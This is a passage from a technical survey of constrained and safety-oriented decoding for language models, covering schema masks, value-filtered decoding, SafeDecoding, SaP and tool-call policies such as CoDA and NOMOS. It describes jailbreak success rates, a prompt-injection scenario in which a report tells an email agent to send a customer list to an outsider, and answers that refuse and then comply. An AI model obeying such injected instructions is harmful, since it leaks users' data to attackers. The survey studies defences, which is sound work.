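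*Harmful or Beneficial?* and *The Format Tax* agree that most of the loss comes from what the prompt asks for. When Llama3-8B had to reason inside a JSON field, it scored 2% on Last Letter even with both constraints, compared with 71% when it reasoned in prose first. The papers disagree about the remaining 1.6 points, partly over scoring and partly over what the proof covers, since it treats the reasoning as given, whereas Lee and colleagues applied the mask while the model reasoned.

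The assumption can also fail by accident. Because it concerns tokens, a mask that blocks bridge tokens, like the naive one Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tested, can break it even when the right answer fits the schema. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a more serious case. If a developer switches on a JSON schema for an agent that also has tools, the mask can make the tokens that begin a tool call unreachable, so the agent has to answer without looking up information it needs.

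### Wrong answers in valid schemas

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) studied models small enough to run on a user's own device. Across three of them, enforcing a schema with only an answer field raised the share of valid outputs from 62% to 100% but lowered the share of right answers from 20% to 11%. On two-step arithmetic, the share of right answers fell from 32% to 5%, probably because the schema left no room to write out the intermediate steps. One of the three models, SmolLM2, did better with the schema because it was bad at producing JSON without it.

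Ray is most concerned about outputs that fit the schema but are wrong, which rose from 50% to 89%. A program can detect malformed JSON and request another output, but checking the format won't reveal that a well-formed answer is false.

In a second experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned meeting requests into calendar entries. All 200 entries fit the schema both when the format was only in the prompt and when the schema was enforced, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% to 48% with enforcement. Of the 104 incorrect entries, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute booking, which a calendar would accept as valid.

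This result is hard to reconcile with the proof. The schema allowed any whole number of minutes from one upwards, including the right answers. Because the unmasked answers all fitted the schema, a complete mask would have had almost nothing to remove and could not have caused a 43.5-point loss. Either the decoder's grammar was narrower than the schema, for example by requiring a particular order of fields, or the two runs differed in some other way. Ray treats the loss as a property of the whole serving system, and found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed between two decoding engines. The proof is therefore a poor substitute for testing the actual engine, which a developer can do by comparing its masked and unmasked answers. If nearly all the unmasked answers were valid but masking changes many of them, something is wrong with the mask.

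Larger models seem to have less trouble. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) enforced the schema for three commercial models on 115 questions about audio recordings, and the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points. But valid output often contains wrong values, with or without a mask. In the benchmark's main test, all 21 models produced valid JSON at least 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of values right.

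### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If answers get worse because the model has to reason inside a format, the obvious fix is to let it finish reasoning first. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In the first, the model answered freely and then rewrote its answer in the required format. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and got worse in two, but this method used roughly twice as many tokens. In the second, the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before writing its formatted answer. Results improved in 43 comparisons but got worse in 11, and the scratchpad didn't help on the writing task.

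Nguyen and colleagues have the model reason freely and then format its answer in a single pass. The model writes without a mask until it produces its end token, which would normally stop generation. The decoder instead turns the mask on, and the model adds its answer as JSON. With Llama3-8B, this method scored 77.9% on GSM8K, compared with 74.7% when a second model extracted the answer from the reasoning, and 48.9% in the 2024 results for reasoning inside JSON. It added only 5 to 20 tokens.

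Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of trigger. When the team let an opening brace switch the mask on as well, the model sometimes used a brace partway through its reasoning, which the mask then cut off. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by more than 30%.

Waiting also weakens the format guarantee. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026), which describes a system that marks passages in a text, notes that the system's guarantee holds only if the model finishes reasoning. If the model runs out of tokens first, the answer is empty. That is acceptable for most products, because a program can easily detect an empty answer.

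### Constraints that exclude answers on purpose

The proof assumes that a constraint leaves every answer available, as a format constraint is meant to. A safety policy is meant to block some answers, including correct ones, so the assumption fails where the policy applies. Lee and colleagues state that their findings cover only constraints on presentation.

The policy is meant to reduce accuracy on forbidden questions, so the problem is what the model writes instead of the answer. Suppose a pharmacy masks all numbers in its assistant's output to keep it from stating doses. A customer asks how many tablets to take. The model begins with "You should take" with probability 0.7 and with "Please ask your pharmacist" with probability 0.3. After "You should take", the next word is a number with probability 0.98 and "several" with probability 0.02.

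The mask changes nothing at the first step, because neither opening contains a number. At the next step it removes the numbers, leaving only "several". The chance of the referral stays at 30%, but the chance that the assistant tells the customer to take several tablets rises from 1.4% to 70%. That instruction is less safe than the correct dose.

The proof holds if we count the referral as the right answer, because the mask allows the referral and so can't lower its probability. But that guarantee is weak when the probability starts at 30% and stays there. Grammar-aligned decoding, which weights each opening by the chance that it leads to a permitted ending, would raise it to about 96%. Safety training that makes the model prefer the referral would also help, as would checking the request before the model starts writing.

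The mask also applies to questions that nobody wanted to forbid, such as when the pharmacy closes, because the right answer contains a number too. How much a false positive like this harms the answer depends on how easily the model can put it another way. *Harmful or Beneficial?* includes a small test of this, in which four models classified film reviews. The prompt asked for the word "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask blocked both words and allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, to between 76% and 86%.

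The paper calls this result promising for content filtering. That holds for harmless questions, where the models mostly managed to give the right answer in other words, but the same ability lets a model answer a harmful question while avoiding the banned words. The test was also easy, because the researchers had supplied a list of substitutes, and computer code often has none. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) blocked the word beginnings that models would otherwise have used, and found that they could turn to synonyms in prose, but that nearly every score on a standard set of programming problems fell to zero.

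*Don't Say It!* (2026) describes two ways to ban words. The first masks every token related to a forbidden word's stem, which sometimes blocks harmless words with the same root. The second lets the model finish each word, compares the word's stem with the forbidden ones, and goes back to rewrite the word if they match. The second method leaves more harmless text unchanged.

A softer ban would do less damage to harmless answers. *Antislop* (2025) presents a tool that suppresses overused phrases with adjustable strength. At a strength of 0.4, it suppresses them in 90% of ordinary writing but allows them when a user explicitly asks for them. This suits clichés, which a model should be able to use when it has no good alternative. A safety policy, however, has to hold even when a user asks for the forbidden content and nothing else would answer the question.

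## Value-filtered decoding and rules about meaning

A grammar covers only the form of a text, but harm depends on its meaning and context, so no practical grammar separates harmful text from harmless text. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) makes the same point about handwritten safety rules.

Often the harm is also in text that the model hasn't written yet. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) give the example of a story that has reached "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The next word could be "his", as in "his coat", or "her", which is a harmless word but makes the story more likely to turn violent.

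*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single word can change whether a model's response is safe. A user asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town. When the model warned that this is usually illegal without "permission", it went on to write a step-by-step guide. When it used the word "authorization" instead, it explained that firefighters need the hydrants and advised against opening them. Someone writing rules about words would have no obvious reason to prefer one of these to the other.

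To enforce a rule about meaning, a decoder needs a value function, which estimates from an unfinished text how safe the finished text will be. Grammar-aligned decoding estimates something similar, the chance that a text will end up valid. But a program can check whether a finished text is valid, while a person or another model has to judge whether it is safe.

### Earlier methods

Researchers began scoring tokens for meaning before chat assistants were common. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) trains a small language model to write two kinds of text, such as toxic and non-toxic. Suppose the two kinds are equally likely so far, and a candidate token has probability 0.02 in non-toxic text and 0.08 in toxic text. By Bayes' rule, if the token is added, the text has a 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 20% chance of being non-toxic. The decoder uses these chances to reweight the main model's probabilities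 and removes the lowest-scoring tokens.

GeDi needs two runs of the small model for each token written, whereas an ordinary classifier would need 20,000 or more because it would have to read each candidate separately. GeDi slowed GPT-2 XL from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds per token, while an earlier method that adjusted the model's internal states took 3.1 seconds.

DExperts uses an expert model trained on harmless comments and an anti-expert trained on toxic ones. It multiplies each token's probability by (expert's probability / anti-expert's probability)^α, where α sets the strength. At α = 2, the setting used in the paper, a token whose probability under the expert is half that under the anti-expert keeps a quarter of its weight. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52% of prompts. DExperts reduced this to 13% and GeDi to 22%. Both made the text less natural, as measured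 by how improbable it was under a larger model, but the effect was much larger for GeDi. An anti-expert trained for about three minutes on some 650 toxic comments, with a matching expert, did about as well as GeDi.

GeDi and DExperts adjust every token, whereas *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adjusts only the first two. The researchers noticed that even when a jailbreak succeeds, the openings of a refusal are usually still among the model's most likely tokens. Their method makes these openings more probable, using a second copy of the model trained to refuse harmful requests. Correcting every token would have been slow and might have made ordinary answers too cautious. The start also matters most, because earlier research had found that a model that begins by agreeing tends to comply.

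SafeDecoding reduced the success rates of six published attacks on Vicuna, a model with weak safety training, from between 40% and 100% to between 0% and 9%. Generation took 7% longer, and Vicuna's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10.

The method's weakness is that the model can still go wrong after the second token. In 31 of 250 answers, the model refused and then complied anyway. Xu and colleagues counted any answer containing a stock refusal phrase as a failed attack, so their attack success rates would not include these cases. GPT-4's harm ratings also fell sharply, so the improvement is real, but the success rates probably overstate it. An answer can also begin with a proper warning and go wrong only later, as the hydrant answer did.

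### Estimating the chance of a safe ending

Einbinder and colleagues' method, value-filtered decoding, can act at any point in an answer. It defines the value of an unfinished answer as the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model continues freely. As with the chance of validity in grammar-aligned decoding, an exact calculation would take too long, so the team trained a small network to estimate it:

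1. They took 5,000 prompts and had the model answer each one 16 or 24 times, depending on the dataset.
2. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each finished answer was safe. The researchers agreed with it on 256 of 280 examples they checked.
3. They gave every token in an answer the label of the whole answer. A harmless opening sentence therefore counts as unsafe if the answer later turned harmful.
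4. They trained a three-layer network to predict this label from the model's internal state at each token.

The third step makes the network look ahead. If half the answers that begin in a certain way end badly, the network should learn to give that beginning a value of about 0.5.

### Filtering the tokens

The decoder has one setting, a cut-off c. It removes every token that would bring the value below c and rescales the probabilities of the rest, as a grammar mask does.

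Suppose an answer can begin with one of three tokens, A, B or C, and the cut-off is 0.9. The last column shows an older method, Controlled Decoding, which multiplies each probability by e^(λ × value), with λ = 10, without removing any tokens.

| First token | Model's probability | Estimated chance of a safe ending | Value filter, c = 0.9 | Controlled Decoding, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.5% |
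| B | 30% | 95% | 75% | 66% |
| C | 10% | 99% | 25% | 33% |

Without control, the chance of a safe ending is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 62.4%. Both methods raise it to about 96%. The value filter keeps B three times as likely as C, as in the original model, while Controlled Decoding makes it only twice as likely. If all three tokens had values above 0.9, the filter would change nothing, but Controlled Decoding would still raise the probability of the safest. Einbinder and colleagues prove that their filter stays closer to the model's own probabilities at each step, measured by KL divergence, than any other way of excluding tokens below the cut-off.

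In practice, the decoder samples tokens instead of scoring the whole vocabulary. It draws one token from the model and keeps it if its value passes the cut-off. Otherwise it draws 39 more and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest value, so the cut-off isn't quite a hard constraint.

The team proves that, with exact values, the filter would never make the answers to any prompt less safe on average, and the chance of a safe ending would never fall below c. Their assumptions also imply a stronger result, that an exact filter would never finish an unsafe answer, because such an answer has a value of 0, which is below any cut-off. Any harm that gets through in practice must come from errors in the estimates, from steps where no candidate passed, or from the judge that supplied the labels.

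### The bound on needless interventions

Filtering also changes answers that would have been safe anyway. In the example, 24% of all answers would begin with A and still end safely. Since 62.4% of answers would be safe without the filter, it needlessly changes at least 38% of the safe ones. Einbinder and colleagues want to limit this rate because any change might make an answer less helpful or fluent.

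With exact values, they prove that for a prompt the model answers safely with probability p:

share of safe answers changed ≤ c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

For example, if the model answers a prompt safely 95% of the time, the odds of an unsafe ending start at 1 to 19. The value drops below a cut-off of 0.5 only if these odds rise past 1 to 1, a 19-fold increase. The proof shows that, among answers that end safely, the odds behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the average after the next bet equals the current amount. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever reaching £19, so the filter changes at most 1 in 19 of the safe answers, or 5.3%.

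The bound is weaker for higher cut-offs and riskier prompts. A cut-off of 0.9 raises it to 47% for the same prompt. For the prompt in the table, the formula gives 540%, which sets no limit.

This proof may not hold when the values are estimated, so the team uses a different guarantee in practice. The operator chooses a maximum rate of needless interventions, α, and the method sets the cut-off using safe answers the model has already written. For each answer, it records the lowest estimated value at any token. In one of the team's datasets, about 860 of 1,000 calibration answers were safe. If α is 5%, the method picks the highest cut-off that leaves no more than 42 of those 860 lowest values below it.

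This second guarantee assumes only that the calibration answers and future safe answers come from the same population. It would hold even if the network's estimates were random numbers, so it limits how often the filter disturbs safe answers but not how much harm gets through. It also holds only on average over all prompts, so a chemistry teacher could see far more interventions than α suggests.

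### What the filter achieved

Einbinder and colleagues used three open-weight models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B) and three collections of prompts, HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared the filter with ordinary decoding, Controlled Decoding and two other methods, ARGS and CARDS, all using the same value estimates. Llama 3.1 8B judged the answers. On HH-RLHF, it rated 84% of the unfiltered answers harmless. With the filter, the results were:

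| Chosen limit α | Harmless | Helpful | Answers left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

The strictest limit on needless interventions brought no measurable gain in safety. To cut harmful answers from 16% to 6.5%, the operator had to let the filter change up to 45% of safe answers. The filter only changes the wording and doesn't block the answer, so this is less serious than it sounds. Some of the fall in helpfulness is also intended, because the judge was instructed to count a refusal to help with a crime as unhelpful.

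In the first row, the filter changed 16.8% of the answers, and safe answers can account for only about four percentage points of that. The filter therefore seems to have changed most of the unsafe answers without making them safe. A low cut-off probably lets the decoder replace a very bad token with one that is better but still bad. The pattern is the same on BeaverTails.

The filter's clearest advantage was that it stayed closer to the original model, leaving many answers unchanged while the other methods changed every one. At similar levels of safety, it was also at least as helpful as the other methods, except on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it had no such advantage.

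The team also added random noise to the estimates to test how the filter performs when they are less accurate. The filter beat Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, and on HH-RLHF its outputs were still 94.5% harmless under heavy noise. But Controlled Decoding was a weak baseline, because the team ran it at λ = 0.2, where it can raise one token's odds against another by at most 22%. Random noise is also easier to withstand than a systematic error, such as failing to recognise a whole category of harm.

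Even without added noise, the network missed 30% of the unsafe answers on HH-RLHF and 47% on BeaverTails when it scored only the first quarter of each answer and the team counted any value below 0.5 as a warning. Its probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, so a cut-off of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of safety.

The filter can turn a safe answer into an unsafe one, as it did in three of the six published examples. In one of them, a user asked how to manipulate people emotionally. The original answer offered "knowledge" and warned about the damage manipulation does. When the filter replaced "knowledge" with "insights", the model went on to list manipulative tactics.

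Setting up the method requires enough computing power to generate and label about 100,000 answers. The added computation during generation depends on how often the method redraws tokens. Going from the mildest setting to the strongest slowed generation by 35%. At the strongest setting, 68% of HH-RLHF answers included a step where no candidate passed. The method needs access to the model's internal states, so only the provider or someone running an open-weight model can use it.

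### LARA and a price on harm

Value filtering considers only safety and leaves helpfulness to the original model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, instead weigh one against the other. Their method, LARA, uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and combines them:

score = helpfulness − λ × harm

Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for harm, and another scores 4 and 1. With λ = 0, the first wins by 5 to 4, but with λ = 0.6, the second wins by 3.4 to 3.2. λ sets how much harm counts against an answer, and developers have usually chosen it by hand. LARA calculates it from a limit on average harm, using 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. Because average harm never rises as λ increases, a quick search finds the lowest λ that meets the limit.

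The penalty on harm must rise steeply as the limit gets stricter. Chittepu and colleagues measured harm on a scale where lower numbers are safer. When LARA picked the most helpful of 20 answers from Llama 3.2 3B with no penalty, harm averaged −3.5. Meeting a limit of −4 required a penalty weight of 0.6, and a limit of −4.5 required 17.4. No weight could achieve −5, because LARA can only choose among answers that the model is able to write. Since the limit applies to the average, many very safe answers can offset a very harmful one.

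The theory covers methods that choose among complete answers. Applying the same score token by token is only a heuristic, because the exact rule would again take too long to compute. In the experiments, choosing the best of 20 complete answers worked better than any token-by-token method. The best token-by-token method used a value function trained to predict the final score. ARGS, which here applied a scorer trained on complete answers to unfinished ones, did poorly.

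Whether the calculated penalty improves safety depends on which models judge the answers. The team tested LARA on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts. According to one pair of scoring models, the chosen answers were very harmful without a penalty, and the calculated penalty gave the best balance of safety and helpfulness of any method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better. But GPT-4o-mini rated the chosen answers about equally safe and equally helpful whether the penalty was zero, 0.6 or 2.

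Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini does not separate the two qualities well, since its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. They may be right, but the scoring models come from the same research group as BeaverTails, which the team also used to train LARA's scorers, so they probably miss some of the same problems LARA does. GPT-4o-mini is an outside judge, and its ratings showed almost no difference, which is a reason for caution.

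### Linear boundaries in the model's internal states

Neither Einbinder's team nor Chittepu's tested its method against jailbreaks. This matters especially for the value filter, because an attacker looks for prompts unlike those in the calibration set. Chen and colleagues did test their method, SaP, against jailbreaks. SaP changes the internal state from which the model computes token probabilities, rather than removing or reweighting tokens directly.

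A model's internal state is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B. SaP treats a state as safe if it satisfies a set of linear rules, each requiring a weighted sum of the state's features to stay below a threshold. Together the rules enclose a safe region in the form of a polytope, a many-sided shape with flat faces. SaP learns the rules from examples labelled only safe or unsafe. As in value-filtered decoding, every token gets the label of the whole answer, so a state can be outside the safe region before any harmful text appears.

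When the team trained SaP on BeaverTails, some fences specialised in types of harm, although the labels didn't specify them. One fence responded strongly to kidnapping and another to bullying. This gives developers some idea of why the method intervened, which a single safety score doesn't.

If the state is inside all the fences, SaP is designed to leave it unchanged. If not, SaP uses 100 small adjustments to look for a small change that brings the state back inside, and the model then computes the next token from the new state. A steering vector, by contrast, pushes the state in one fixed direction.

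Chen and colleagues tested nine attacks on three models. For each model, they trained SaP on examples of the three attacks that worked best, excluding an adaptive attack that they kept for testing. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to check whether SaP had made them less capable.

| Model | Average attack success, before → after | Adaptive attack, before → after | MMLU score, before → after |
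|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.9% → 0.3% | 60% → 2% | 45.8% → 45.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.8% → 3.3% | 100% → 14% | 63.4% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.6% → 11.8% | 100% → 100% | 52.7% → 52.7% |

On Qwen2, SaP did nothing to stop the adaptive attack, while the other eight attacks succeeded only 0.8% of the time on average. An attacker needs only one method that works, so Qwen2's overall average is a poor measure of how safe it is. Ministral's figures may also make it look safer than it is, because SaP made its output incoherent under many of the attacks, and a nonsensical answer counts as a failed attack even though it isn't a proper refusal.

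The team also replaced the fences with an ordinary neural network of similar size. On Ministral, this network distinguished safe text from unsafe text slightly more accurately than the fences did (92.9% compared with 90.8%). But when the team used it to steer the model, attacks still succeeded about 41% of the time on average. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how well a scorer will guide a decoder.

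The system's response to a warning also affects the results. In another test, the team kept the fences but had the model write "Sorry" as soon as its state crossed one. This stopped nearly every attack on Ministral, including the adaptive one. But the fences raised so many false alarms on ordinary exam questions that the model's MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, barely better than guessing among four options.

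## Constraints on an agent's tool calls and code

An agent acts through tools, which are functions for tasks such as sending an email or making a payment. To use one, the model writes a tool call containing the tool's name and a value for each argument. Ordinary software then reads the call and runs it.

Hard constraints suit tool calls much better than prose. Dangerous advice can take countless forms, so a decoder can only estimate whether a text contains it. But to email Eve, an agent has to put her address in the recipient field, and a program can check with certainty whether that address is on a list.

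### An email tool with permitted recipients

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Alice a summary of a sales report. The email tool has three arguments: recipient, subject and body. The policy permits two recipients, Alice and Bob, who both work with the user. The report contains a prompt injection telling the agent to send the company's customer list to Eve.

The agent reads the report and begins a call to the email tool. For simplicity, we treat each address as one token.

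| Recipient | Model's probability | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Eve | 80% | 0% |
| Alice | 15% | 75% |
| Bob | 5% | 25% |

The agent can't email Eve with this tool, however persuasive the injection is, and the decoder doesn't need to detect the injection to block the email.

The body of the email is still unconstrained. If the model is following the injected instruction when it writes the body, it may send the customer list to Alice or Bob. Another injection might make it send Alice a false summary, which she would probably trust because it came from a colleague.

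The mask also forces the model to pick a recipient, even when the best action is to send nothing. A schema with no field for refusals has the same problem. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) avoids it by letting the model answer "none" or "ask" when it has to fill in a missing value.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) restricted a banking agent to paying accounts that the user had named or dealt with before. No money reached the attacker's account in 288 attacked runs, but in eight of them the agent sent the injected payment to a familiar payee instead.

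### Diffusion language models

The models described so far write from left to right, whereas a diffusion language model drafts a whole passage and improves it over several steps. According to Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide*, DiffusionGemma starts with random tokens and refines 256 in parallel. The main attraction of diffusion models is speed. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) cites NVIDIA's claim that its own diffusion models generate text roughly two to eight times as fast as comparable left-to-right models.

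On each pass, a diffusion language model computes probabilities for every position, and the decoder draws the tokens independently. Dang and Ermon (2026) explain in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* that ordinary masking doesn't work here. Suppose the output must be a two-character number, and the model gives "1" and "." a probability of 50% each in both positions. Since "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, a separate mask on each position removes neither character. The decoder then draws the invalid output ".." a quarter of the time.

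Dang and Ermon's decoder accounts for all the positions together. It represents the rule as a finite automaton (finite state machine), which is enough for many tool calls despite its limit on nesting. It works backwards from the end of the passage to calculate the total probability of all valid endings from each state, then uses these totals to weight its draws. In the example, ".." has probability zero and the other three strings have probability one third each.

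These totals play the same role as c in grammar-aligned decoding. Computing c exactly is too slow for a left-to-right model, but computing the totals exactly is feasible here because, within a single pass, a token's probability doesn't depend on which other tokens the decoder draws. The odds are therefore exact for each pass, but not for the finished text.

The output always satisfies the constraint. On a standard set of tool-calling tasks, the constraint raised the accuracy of Dream-7B, an open-weight diffusion model, from 63.9% to 71.5% when the decoder took the most probable tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random. Processing the positions one by one more than doubled generation time. Repeatedly splitting the passage in half and processing the halves in parallel reduced the extra time to 4%.

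### How CoDA corrects each draft

*Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDA, a method that uses diffusion to enforce security policies on agents. Each policy lists the tools that the agent may use for a task and can also restrict sensitive arguments, such as recipients and account numbers. CoDA fixes the policy before the agent reads any outside material, so a prompt injection can't change it.

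Suppose the policy allows messages only to Alice, and the current draft has Eve in the recipient field. Each pass has four steps:

1. The model computes probabilities for every position.
2. CoDA takes the most probable token at each position to get a provisional draft. A parser finds the tool names and sensitive fields in it.
3. CoDA removes the probability of tokens that don't fit a permitted value. Eve's name becomes impossible in the recipient field, while the probabilities outside the restricted fields stay the same. As with value-filtered decoding, the result stays as close to the model's own probabilities as the restrictions allow.
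4. The decoder uses the corrected probabilities to produce the next draft.

Restricting each token separately would cause the same problem as in the number example. If the permitted names were Alice, split into "Al" and "ice", and Bob, split into "B" and "ob", the decoder could write "Alob". CoDA therefore stores the permitted values as a tree of token sequences and allows only combinations that spell a complete value.

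A correction can also make nearby text wrong. If CoDA replaces a forbidden tool with a permitted one, the arguments may still belong to the old tool. CoDA then turns the arguments back into noise so that the model can rewrite them.

### Attack rates and task success

Cardei and colleagues tested CoDA on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent performs simulated office, travel and banking tasks while reading material that may contain injections. An automated attacker had up to 100 attempts to revise each injection. The table gives the results for DiffusionGemma. The oracle policies are AI drafts that people revised over several rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote a set of automatic policies without human help, and the ranges in the table cover all three sets.

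| | Slack | Workspace | Travel | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, no policy | 95% | 29% | 74% | 78% |
| Attacks that succeeded, oracle policy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, automatic policy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9–12.5% |
| Tasks completed, no policy | 63% | 50% | 25% | 54% |
| Tasks completed, oracle policy | 67% | 52% | 69% | 44% |
| Tasks completed, automatic policy | 48–52% | 46–54% | 60–66% | 51–55% |

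The oracle also stopped every attack on a second model, LLaDA-2 Mini, but this model was much worse at the tasks. It completed 26% of the Slack tasks without a policy and 7% with the oracle's policy.

The zeros are good evidence that CoDA enforces its policies, but weaker evidence that a real product would be safe. The team refined some oracle policies using test results during development, and treats them as an upper bound. The automatic policies are a more realistic test, and on Banking they did worse than a guardrail that relied on prompting a model, with no mask. That guardrail let through 6% of attacks and completed 56% of the tasks.

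The team also tried applying the oracle policy only on the last pass. Task success fell from 67% to 35% on Slack and from 44% to zero on Banking, probably because the model had no chance to rewrite the text around a correction. With AgentDojo's fixed injections, success on Banking fell only from 45% to 39%.

This supports correcting every draft, but the team didn't compare CoDA with a left-to-right agent under a mask, or with a program that checks each finished call against the same policy and blocks violations. Such a program could enforce the policy just as strictly and would work with any model. CoDA's potential advantage is that the agent may write a permitted call in the first place.

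CoDA added almost no time on Slack. On Workspace the average task took 18.6 seconds instead of 6.3, the largest increase of the four.

### Choosing the policy

A decoder can enforce a policy perfectly and still let an attack through if the policy permits it. This can happen with CoDA's automatic policies, where an AI model chooses the tools and decides whether to restrict their arguments, and CoDA's code works out the permitted values. For banking tasks, the code looks for those values in the user's request and existing account records, and leaves the field unrestricted if it finds none. But on Workspace and Travel, CoDA withholds a tool until it has a permitted value for each protected field, which may explain why no attack got through there.

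Yu and colleagues found a similar weakness in Progent, an earlier defence in which an AI model writes a policy for each request and code enforces it. Of the 16 attacks that succeeded in their banking tests, 12 exploited two requests, one to pay a bill like last month's and one to pay a bill stored in a file. Neither request names an account, so a policy based only on the request can't distinguish the right account from the attacker's.

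NOMOS takes its rules from a written policy for the whole service. In the four tasks where Progent failed, NOMOS blocked all 37 attempts to pay the attacker. It also blocked payment of the genuine bill in the file, because the bill's account number appeared only there. A rule that allowed payments to account numbers found in the file would also allow payments to an attacker who had edited it.

The safest solution is probably to ask the user, as CapLite does. It requires every argument that determines whom or what an action affects to appear in the user's request, unless the user confirms it separately. In tests with 15 open-weight models, none of 13,935 attacks succeeded. The agents completed 29% of tasks under attack, compared with 50% without a defence, and most of the loss came from the small models' poor planning. When Xu and colleagues removed the check on arguments for eight of the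 models, task success without attacks rose by 5.6 percentage points, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

AI models also make mistakes when they write the rules themselves. When the same 15 models wrote policies for Progent, 14 of them wrote policies that let some attacks through. The policies reduced attack success from 16.7% to 4.9%, but they also reduced normal task success from 59.4% to 43.8%, so they were too loose in some places and too strict in others. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model given one attempt wrote faulty rules for 62.5% of policies meant to deny access. Some of these rules compiled without errors but prohibited nothing.

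Yu and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which a model turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until then. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have started work. NOMOS catches mistakes like this by comparing each proposed rule with the tools' descriptions, and it repaired or rejected 37% of the rules for an airline and 13% for a shop. This kind of check may still miss a workable rule that permits too much.

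### Secure code before diffusion

Agents also write programs, and whether a program is dangerous often depends on how several lines interact. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent common security flaws by requiring some phrases and blocking others. For example, a program might have to use "snprintf", which limits how much text it writes to memory, instead of the riskier "sprintf". Another constraint required the program to check that a position lies within a list before reading from it.

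The decoder kept several partial programs at once and favoured probable ones at different stages of meeting the requirements. With CodeLlama-34B, the share of programs that were both correct and secure rose from 49% to 61%, compared with 47% for GPT-4 without constraints. But the share that were correct, whether or not they were secure, fell from 82% to 70%.

Measuring security and correctness together was an important improvement. Under an earlier measure that ignored correctness, a model trained to write secure code scored 72%, but only 29% of its programs were both secure and correct. One program that counted as secure added only comments.

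These constraints were weaker than a true mask because the decoder didn't always satisfy them. The team generated up to 100 programs to collect ten that did. A required phrase can also appear in the wrong place. For example, checking that a pointer (a reference to a place in memory) is valid doesn't help if the program has already used the pointer.

Fu and colleagues also tested a method that revises the whole program at once, as diffusion models do, hoping to make program-wide rules easier to enforce. But the method confused similar punctuation marks, and only 46% of its programs worked, compared with 78% from the same model without constraints.

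### AGDecode and the cost of checking C code

*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) checks what the code does instead of looking for particular phrases. It covers three errors in C code: using a null pointer, dividing by zero, and reading a variable before it has a value. In one test, the model had written a check on a pointer called "arr" and was about to read from it with "arr[". When the team removed the check, AGDecode blocked the bracket.

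AGDecode translates the unfinished program into logical constraints, with gaps for the parts the model hasn't written. A solver, a program that searches for proofs, then checks whether the gaps can be filled safely. This would be sound and complete with a perfect solver, but a real solver sometimes runs out of time. The decoder can then reject the token, which may block good code, or accept it, since a later check may settle whether the code is safe.

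The team accepted such tokens in its experiments. CodeLlama-13B wrote solutions to 77 programming tasks at each of three temperatures, and the solver had five seconds per check. Between 21.7% and 25.4% of checks timed out, which alone added about a minute per program. The solver usually rejected bad tokens within two milliseconds but took a median of one to two seconds to approve a good one.

Short, unfinished pieces of code can be the hardest to check. If the model has written only "i" inside the brackets of a list, the solver has to consider every expression that begins with that letter. The check is often simple once the statement is complete, so Maghera and colleagues suggest checking at the ends of statements and going back if the code is unsafe. Their system couldn't go back, so an error found late could leave it stuck.

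Even with an unlimited solver, AGDecode would guarantee only the properties in its rules. It has no full model of how C uses memory, so it can't rule out memory errors in general. The evaluation gives examples of blocked errors but doesn't report how many finished programs were safe or worked as intended.

### NVIDIA's grammar for shell commands

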